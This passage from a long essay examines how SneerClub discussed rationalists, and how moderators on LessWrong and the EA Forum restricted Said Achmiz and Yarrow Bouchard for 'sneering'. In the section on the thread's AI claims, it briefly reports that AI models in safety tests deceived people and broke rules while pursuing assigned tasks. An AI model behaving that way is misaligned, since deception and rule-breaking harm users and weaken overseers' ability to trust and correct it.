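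When one member wrote that the fund had spent nearly a million dollars that could have gone to deworming or fighting malaria, another pointed out that effective altruists run a separate fund for global health. The donors had chosen this fund, so nobody had tricked them, and critics should say whether they blame the donors or the grantmakers.

Other attempts were less successful. One member divided $28,000 by 650 copies, got about $43 each, and thought this far too much when an ordinary book costs $10 to $20. But the member had just said HPMOR was about 2,000 pages long, which makes the price about two cents a page, compared with five cents for a 300-page paperback at $15. The member asked for someone else to check the figures, but nobody did. Another joked that it was unethical *not* to steal effective altruists' money.

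*Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?* comes closer to the discussion Aaronson wanted. In 2023 many AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a member who took the danger seriously asked what the others thought. Several answered that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, such as surveillance and unfair automated loan decisions, and recommended Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One suspected that the alarm was a way to raise funds, and another replied that many signatories didn't work on AI safety and had nothing to gain. A third member said that a perpetual motion machine is no more plausible when a physics professor talks about it. Someone was about to answer that physics professors never do, but looked it up, found research on "time crystals", and admitted to being "kind of wrong".

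Some of the thread's claims about AI were weak. One member had yet to see AI do anything that humans fundamentally couldn't, and didn't expect to "for quite a while". The year before, the AI company DeepMind had used its AlphaFold system to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, and had released the results. Biologists can work out a protein's structure by experiment, so the word "fundamentally" makes the member's claim easier to defend, but they had done this for only a small fraction of that number. Another member said that chatbots were incapable of intent, "much less hostile intent". A dissenter objected that the worry was about harm as a side effect of some other goal. In safety tests since then, AI models have deceived people and broken rules while pursuing an assigned task. Philosophers may dispute whether that counts as intent, but the dissenter's description of the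 danger fits this behaviour better than the other member's does.

Another argument has held up better. Members denied that an AI could quickly make itself superintelligent just by thinking hard, because improvement takes experiments, repeated testing and hardware. The dissenter complained that they had changed the idea to make it look stupid, since an AI might quickly run many experiments and improve its own code. A member answered that it would still have only its existing hardware and model of the outside world. Programmers now use AI to write code, including code for AI research, which gives the dissenter some support, but factories still have to make new chips.

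The dissenter later added a note saying the moderators had banned them for disagreeing. Members had been discussing Aaronson's questions at length, which the moderators treated as a problem, and a moderator locked the thread as a "worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club".

The title of *Off to see the Wizards* describes a path to Nazism that runs from LessWrong through Slate Star Codex to Steve Sailer, a blogger who writes about race and IQ. The evidence was a study of 44 neo-Nazis' accounts of how they became radicals, one of which featured Slate Star Codex. The member who posted it said so at once, noted the small sample and hoped for a larger one. Others asked for good evidence against race science to show people who were new to it. One member thought that citations only invite attacks on the source, and that arguing in one's own words worked slightly better. When a visitor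 mocked them for using a single case to prove the blog "evil", a member reasonably demanded to know who had used that word, but the two were soon insulting each other's reading comprehension.

Schiff had hoped for a substantive critique, and one appeared in August 2025, when a physicist posted a long review of Aaronson's book *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* to SneerClub on awful.systems. The reviewer called the tone smarmy, but most of the review is technical. For example, the reviewer argues that Aaronson misdescribes a theorem by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen by basing it on a standard experiment too weak to yield their result. Readers can check this claim against Conway and Kochen's paper.

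### An invitation to both sides

A LessWrong member once asked LessWrong's readers what basic thing they would tell SneerClub's users to bridge the gap between their worldviews, and put the reverse question on SneerClub. The member wanted answers that were free of jargon and painfully earnest. One reply mentions the *New York Times* article about Alexander, so the exchange took place no earlier than February 2021. The MetaFilter post *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021) announced the article on the 13th of that month.

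The question failed on both SneerClub and LessWrong. SneerClub's copy soon came down. One of its moderators then went on LessWrong, called its users delusional for reading the sidebar literally, and explained that the quotation was sarcastic. One LessWrong commenter wrote that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw their dung at you, and quoted the saying about wrestling with a pig. Another thought this was unfair to chimpanzees, who might learn sign language and answer coherently. A third was sure that SneerClub's users cared only about status. The person who asked the question eventually retracted it.

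Some LessWrong members objected. One said there must be better ways to show that they were different from SneerClub than comparing its members to apes. Another mocked the idea that only the other side chases status. A third thought SneerClub understood the rationalist worldview well enough but rejected it.

The most useful reply separated people who were happy to think of themselves as bullies from people who had drifted into the forum and absorbed the bullies' stories. Its author saw no point in talking to the bullies but thought the others worth persuading, by speaking to them earnestly and directly, as one would to anyone else. Sad anon and the subscriber who apologised to Aaronson were roughly in the second group, although sad anon already had a low opinion of the Culture War thread before reading SneerClub.

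## Sneering as grounds for moderation on LessWrong and the EA Forum

When one LessWrong user asked another to define sneering, the second user described it as mockery, of a fellow member or an outsider, meant "to make other people think less of the target". Someone in the exchange wondered how anyone could persuade others to dismiss a comment without sneering at it, since exclusion hurts even when it is polite.

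The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, has a rule against sneering. In a reminder included in *Moderator Comments*, by Addison, Cheng and colleagues, the moderator Toby Tremlett told users "Don't sneer or be snarky", but said that substantive disagreements are "fine and expected". In 2025 and 2026, moderators on both the EA Forum and LessWrong used the word "sneer" to help explain why they were restricting regular members.

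### The ban on Said Achmiz

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had commented there since 2010 and had built GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, as well as a site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays. Habryka wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that these projects had made him much slower to ban Achmiz, and that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. An earlier rate limit of three comments per post per week, imposed for three months, had worked only for a while.

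Habryka mainly feared what he called the sneer attractor, a state of vague, shared contempt that online communities tend to slide into. His examples include SneerClub, RationalWiki and parts of Reddit. The first of two causes he suggests is that sneerers never say exactly what is wrong, so each reader can fill in a different complaint. Suppose thirty people upvote the comment "Of course he would write this". Ten may think the author is mistaken, ten that he is a bigot and ten that he is a bore. The comment appears to have thirty supporters, but no single complaint has more than ten. If someone asks what the comment means, the sneerer can say it was ironic.

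The second cause is that sneerers aren't building anything together. People who trade or work together have to communicate well enough to get results, but sneerers only have to have fun. If LessWrong went this way, Habryka expected fewer people to risk new ideas, until the site was nearly deserted and little remained but complaints about its surroundings.

He also described the opposite danger, the "LinkedIn attractor", named after the professional networking site, in which members of a profession praise each other and keep their disputes private because each gains from protecting the others' reputations. This harms outsiders who need to know whom to trust. His example is a group of doctors who refuse to take part in a randomised trial to find out which of them are most effective. A group can do both, praising its members while sneering at everyone else.

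Many users told Habryka that Achmiz kept LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn. Habryka agreed that Achmiz helped, but thought that he also pushed the site towards sneering and that this mattered more.

Achmiz doesn't fit either cause well. Habryka himself rated Achmiz's worst comments above a SneerClub comment he had quoted, noting that Achmiz explained himself when asked. Zack M. Davis (2026), in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, made the same point more strongly, writing that Achmiz is "quite willing to say out loud what his problem is". Achmiz had also built things with the people he criticised. The case for the ban therefore depends less on the sneer attractor than on the burden his comments placed on the people who had to answer them.

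### The argument from unequal effort

Habryka describes a typical thread in which Achmiz asks a short question or complains that a term is vague. The author writes a long answer, Achmiz calls it inadequate, and the author tries again. When somebody asks what standard the author has failed to meet, Achmiz denies judging anyone and says he is only discussing the subject. The author gives up, feels that many people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

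The critic has the easier job at every step, because a critic doesn't have to explain anything and can leave at any time. Habryka's best guess is that an acceptable reply takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. At that rate, if a critic wrote ten comments in an hour, the author would need five hours to answer them. He compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with so many requests that it can't serve anyone. A persistent critic could overwhelm almost any author this way, however good their work.

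The ratio doesn't distinguish good criticism from bad, though, because a question that exposes a fatal flaw may also take a minute to ask and an hour to answer. Habryka's argument also assumes that authors can't safely ignore the bad questions, and he gives two reasons to believe this. First, Achmiz had written in 2020 that an author who fails to answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant", and readers who saw his questions could easily assume that silence was an admission. Second, votes gave authors little protection. Few people downvote a question, and Habryka believed that about three replies into a thread, almost nobody was still voting except moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. But he doesn't normally look at who votes for what, and he admitted that he wasn't confident this was happening.

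Habryka also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence is worth G to the offender and the chance of getting caught is p, a penalty has to exceed G/p to deter it. With a gain of 10 and a one-in-five chance, it has to exceed 50. He concluded that moderators should punish veiled hostility more heavily than open hostility, because it is harder to prove. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent people. If moderators find it hard to prove that a question was a veiled insult, they will sometimes punish people who were only asking, and a heavier penalty makes that mistake worse.

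The post also sets rules for other users. Under these rules, commenters are partly responsible for a hidden meaning that a substantial share of readers keep finding in their comments, and moderators may judge the "vibe" of a comment without explaining how its words produce it. Habryka allowed for the occasional misreading. Even so, if moderators accuse someone of sneering on this basis, that person may have no particular sentence to defend.

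### What Achmiz said in reply

To show Achmiz at his worst, Habryka used a thread under a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman about how to explain things. Hoffman had complained that schools teach skills unconnected to students' ordinary lives, and that these skills don't resemble those in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories either. Achmiz quoted the two remarks and added, "Hm." When Hoffman asked what he meant, Achmiz eventually pointed out that the stories are fictional. Hoffman later left the discussion in frustration. According to Habryka, Achmiz had refused to do much "cognitive labor" in the rest of the thread.

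Achmiz answered that he had later written more than a dozen comments in the thread on the subject itself, totaling almost 6,000 words. Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time and had wanted to see it as a separate post, which is hard to reconcile with Habryka's description of the thread. The comments are a weaker answer to the complaint about the burden on authors, since an author has to read a long explanation before replying to it.

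Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone at a mathematics seminar who keeps asking easily answered questions until the other attendees lose patience. Achmiz replied that his questions were not easily answered. He invited readers to check every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone had readily given them. He gave no count himself, but the test is a good one. If authors who claimed that something was common could rarely name a case, his questions were worth asking. Such questions would also have taken longer than most to answer, so a high count of unanswered ones would support Habryka's view that they were a burden as well as Achmiz's view that they were useful.

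Achmiz also objected to the post's opening, where Habryka says he had tried to get Achmiz to "understand and learn" how to be a good commenter. Achmiz thought this presented a disagreement about rules as one man's failure to learn. Habryka answered that he had written "by my lights", which marked it as a personal judgement. Achmiz listed alternatives to a ban, such as a better way to ignore users, separate areas with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Habryka said his post contained such rules, though he expected Achmiz to dislike them.

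Much of their exchange concerned a footnote saying that many top authors gave Achmiz as a top reason for not posting. Achmiz said there were no confirmed examples. Habryka then found a comment in which the writer Duncan Sabien had told Achmiz that he kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. When Achmiz pressed him on what made someone a "top author", Habryka said it was roughly his own opinion of who contributed most.

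Davis checked two other people Habryka had named. Scott Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience of him. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz turned from negative to positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that he recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019 and that Falkovich's case was complicated. Davis concluded that only Sabien clearly fitted the claim, but he also listed other authors who disliked Achmiz's comments. One of them, Trinley Goldenberg, reported "a strong sense of sneer" and thanked the moderators for the ban.

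Another moderator, Ben Pace, said that Achmiz had misunderstood the role of complaints in the decision. According to Pace, the problem was that Achmiz's comments drained people's energy and led nowhere. He said the complaints were a sign of this, and that moderators would not ban someone over complaints they thought baseless. Pace added that Achmiz had called a true statement of Habryka's "hilariously false" to lower Habryka's status, and predicted that Achmiz would deny it.

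### Were the criticisms right?

Davis, a friend of Achmiz, published his critique of about 18,000 words in May 2026. He mainly objects that Habryka describes how Achmiz's comments made people feel and hardly ever asks whether they were correct. For example, Hoffman's post had used yeast as an example, and he said that it would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions warning that naive methods give poor results. Habryka presented this as one more insinuation that Hoffman had failed, without saying whether Achmiz was right about cider. If Achmiz was right, treating his comment as mere hostility would commit the Typical Sneer Fallacy.

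Jimmy, a commenter who took no position on the ban, thought that Davis had missed what was wrong with the "Hm." Achmiz had not said that he might have misread the post, and when Hoffman asked, he replied that he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote. Jimmy read this as implying that Hoffman was too stupid to belong on LessWrong. Achmiz could have made the same objection without contempt by asking whether the argument failed once one noticed that the stories were fiction, and what he was missing.

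Another commenter said it is helpful to point out that a sum in a proof should start from 1 instead of 0, even if the error doesn't invalidate the proof, but only annoying to tell someone who wants to "fill my car with gas" that the gas goes in the tank. The commenter thought the "Hm." was closer to the second kind of correction. Davis answered that people who don't want criticism have a motive to describe real errors as quibbles, and that readers can downvote the quibbles.

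Davis gave the same answer to the argument from effort. Checking a claim is often easier than producing one, so most questions take less effort to ask than to answer, and he argued that an honest author should be glad of a critic who works for free. One commenter objected that people have limited time and can reasonably regret spending it on marginal criticism. He replied that a short comment about a real flaw takes little time to read, and that an author too busy to respond shouldn't be able to stop others from seeing it.

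Habryka and Davis disagree about whether LessWrong's readers can recognise a bad question and let an author ignore it. Neither produced voting data that would settle this, but Davis showed that Habryka had left out part of Achmiz's view. Achmiz had explained on the day of his 2020 remark that the author didn't have to be the one who answered, and in 2023 he had told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought useless.

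Davis also argued that a site-wide ban was unnecessary because established authors could already bar individual users from their own posts. Eight authors had barred Achmiz. One commenter had not known about this option, and another complained that Achmiz and Davis called people cowards for using it, which made the option harder to use. Davis said that Achmiz had arguably done this but that he himself had not. He supports the feature but thinks people should be free to criticise how others use it.

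The moderator Vaniver defended the ban without claiming that Achmiz's criticisms were false. He argued that Achmiz and Davis gave no weight to some harms that a community has to consider, such as authors losing the will to post. His model was the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in seventeenth-century London, which he thought had succeeded partly because it looked after its members' feelings and so kept them sending in results. Davis thought the experimental method was a more likely explanation, and Vaniver admitted that he was relying mainly on one historian. A third commenter, who had read some of the original sources, said that the early scientists had designed their manners to make criticism easier, so that asking a gentleman how he had done an experiment no longer cast doubt on his honour. If so, the example supports using courtesy to make claims easier to check, but not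 shielding authors from scrutiny.

A commenter who had once run the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, found Achmiz's presence clearly valuable and had felt safer in some threads because of him, but thought the moderators were right to ban him if they could no longer cope with the burden. The commenter suggested barring him from everyone's posts by default and letting authors readmit him. The commenter also guessed that his questions caused so much trouble because he asked them as a beginner might, then tested the loose definitions authors gave to help him as a critic would. If he had challenged authors openly from the start, the commenter thought, they could have admitted that an idea was useful but not yet precise.

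Davis doubted that expressing disdain openly would have helped. Habryka had said he could handle open disdain, but when Davis wrote of "pathetic cry-bullying" in an earlier dispute, Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned. Davis inferred that the moderators' real rule was to protect the feelings and reputations of insiders, though he was less sure of this than of his other arguments. The warning has a simpler explanation, since a moderator can want people to state their criticisms plainly and still object to insults.

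Davis's evidence about later discussion of the ban is more troubling. In September 2025 a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed the post from the public listings and turned it into a comment under his own post, saying he didn't want to argue the case again in many places. Davis examined 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case of moderators hiding an established user's post against the user's wishes. The moderators did allow Davis's critique on LessWrong, where Vaniver answered it. Davis did not expect them to lift the ban, which runs until August 2028.

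### The EA Forum's limit on Yarrow Bouchard

In January 2026 the EA Forum's moderators limited Yarrow Bouchard to two comments a week, indefinitely, and warned that a full ban might follow. Bouchard was a prolific critic of the belief, common on the forum, that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) will arrive soon. When she later mentioned the limit in a discussion, Tremlett defended it. He said the moderators had acted because of how she disagreed with people, primarily her "repeatedly sneer-y and snarky comments", and because her disputes were unproductive and wore people down. He had told her privately that she read others too literally and was too defensive, but that critical voices like hers were crucial to the forum.

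Tremlett drew on Habryka's argument about effort. He recalled that Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of the words posted on the forum in a week, and said that her long comments were full of misunderstandings that took others a lot of work to correct. He thought she could be a valuable contributor in small doses.

The argument fits Bouchard's case less well than Achmiz's. One commenter pointed out that Achmiz's critics had complained of comments as short as "Examples?", whereas Bouchard put in the effort they said he withheld. She wrote at length, stated her criticisms openly and published many posts of her own. Her replies could still take longer to correct than to write, but only if they were full of misunderstandings, and on a contested subject such as the arrival of AGI, a moderator's judgement of that will depend partly on the moderator's own views. Bouchard called it an editorial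 decision. Another user suggested capping her words instead of her comments if length was the problem, which makes sense because a limit of two comments encourages a writer to make them long.

Bouchard denied sneering. She said she had received three private messages about the matter, totaling 971 words. When she asked for examples of snarky comments, she said, Tremlett told her he had no time to provide them. By her account, the explanation then changed from snark to unproductive disagreement, and she first heard the complaint about the volume of her writing in the public discussion. She had tried to respond to the original complaint, and described drafting one comment three times to soften it.

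Part of the exchange shows that judgements of tone can be unreliable. Bouchard advised Tremlett to be more specific when he asked users to change, and said phrases such as "excess defensiveness" were no more helpful than telling someone to "write better comments". Tremlett took this as snark. Bouchard said she had meant it as earnest feedback and began to wonder whether he had misread her all along. The line about better comments does have an edge, but her advice was practical and included a list of steps for following it.

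She also complained that moderators tolerated mockery of critics. People had called her stupid, accused her of bad faith and used the forum's laughing reaction to ridicule her, and she had never seen moderators remove any of it. Tremlett replied that misusing the reaction breaks the rules and that moderators had almost always at least messaged the offender, usually in private to spare them embarrassment. Private messages would explain why she saw so little enforcement, but they also leave other users unable to check whether moderators treat critics and their opponents alike.

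Other users were divided. One, who rarely had time to post, thanked the moderators and said that long, detailed disputes like this discouraged people from taking part. David Mathers had often argued with Bouchard, which he found stressful, and he thought she was reluctant to concede. He still opposed the restriction, and credited her with noticing important things that others had missed, including a problem in a forecasting study he had cited. A third user thought she had been confrontational but did not deserve the restriction, and that many worse comments went unpunished.

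The moderators sometimes explain their decisions in public. In one notice collected by Addison and colleagues, Will Aldred announced a six-month ban for trolling and said he worried that banning someone who attacked groupthink might make the forum "more like an echo chamber". Tremlett said he would ask his colleagues about publishing such notices more often, and would give more detail on Bouchard's case if they agreed. Another moderator then wrote that he was away because of a family emergency and that the rest of the team had no capacity to continue the discussion. Bouchard said that she had "about 99% given up" on the forum and invited anyone who still wanted to argue to find her on Substack.
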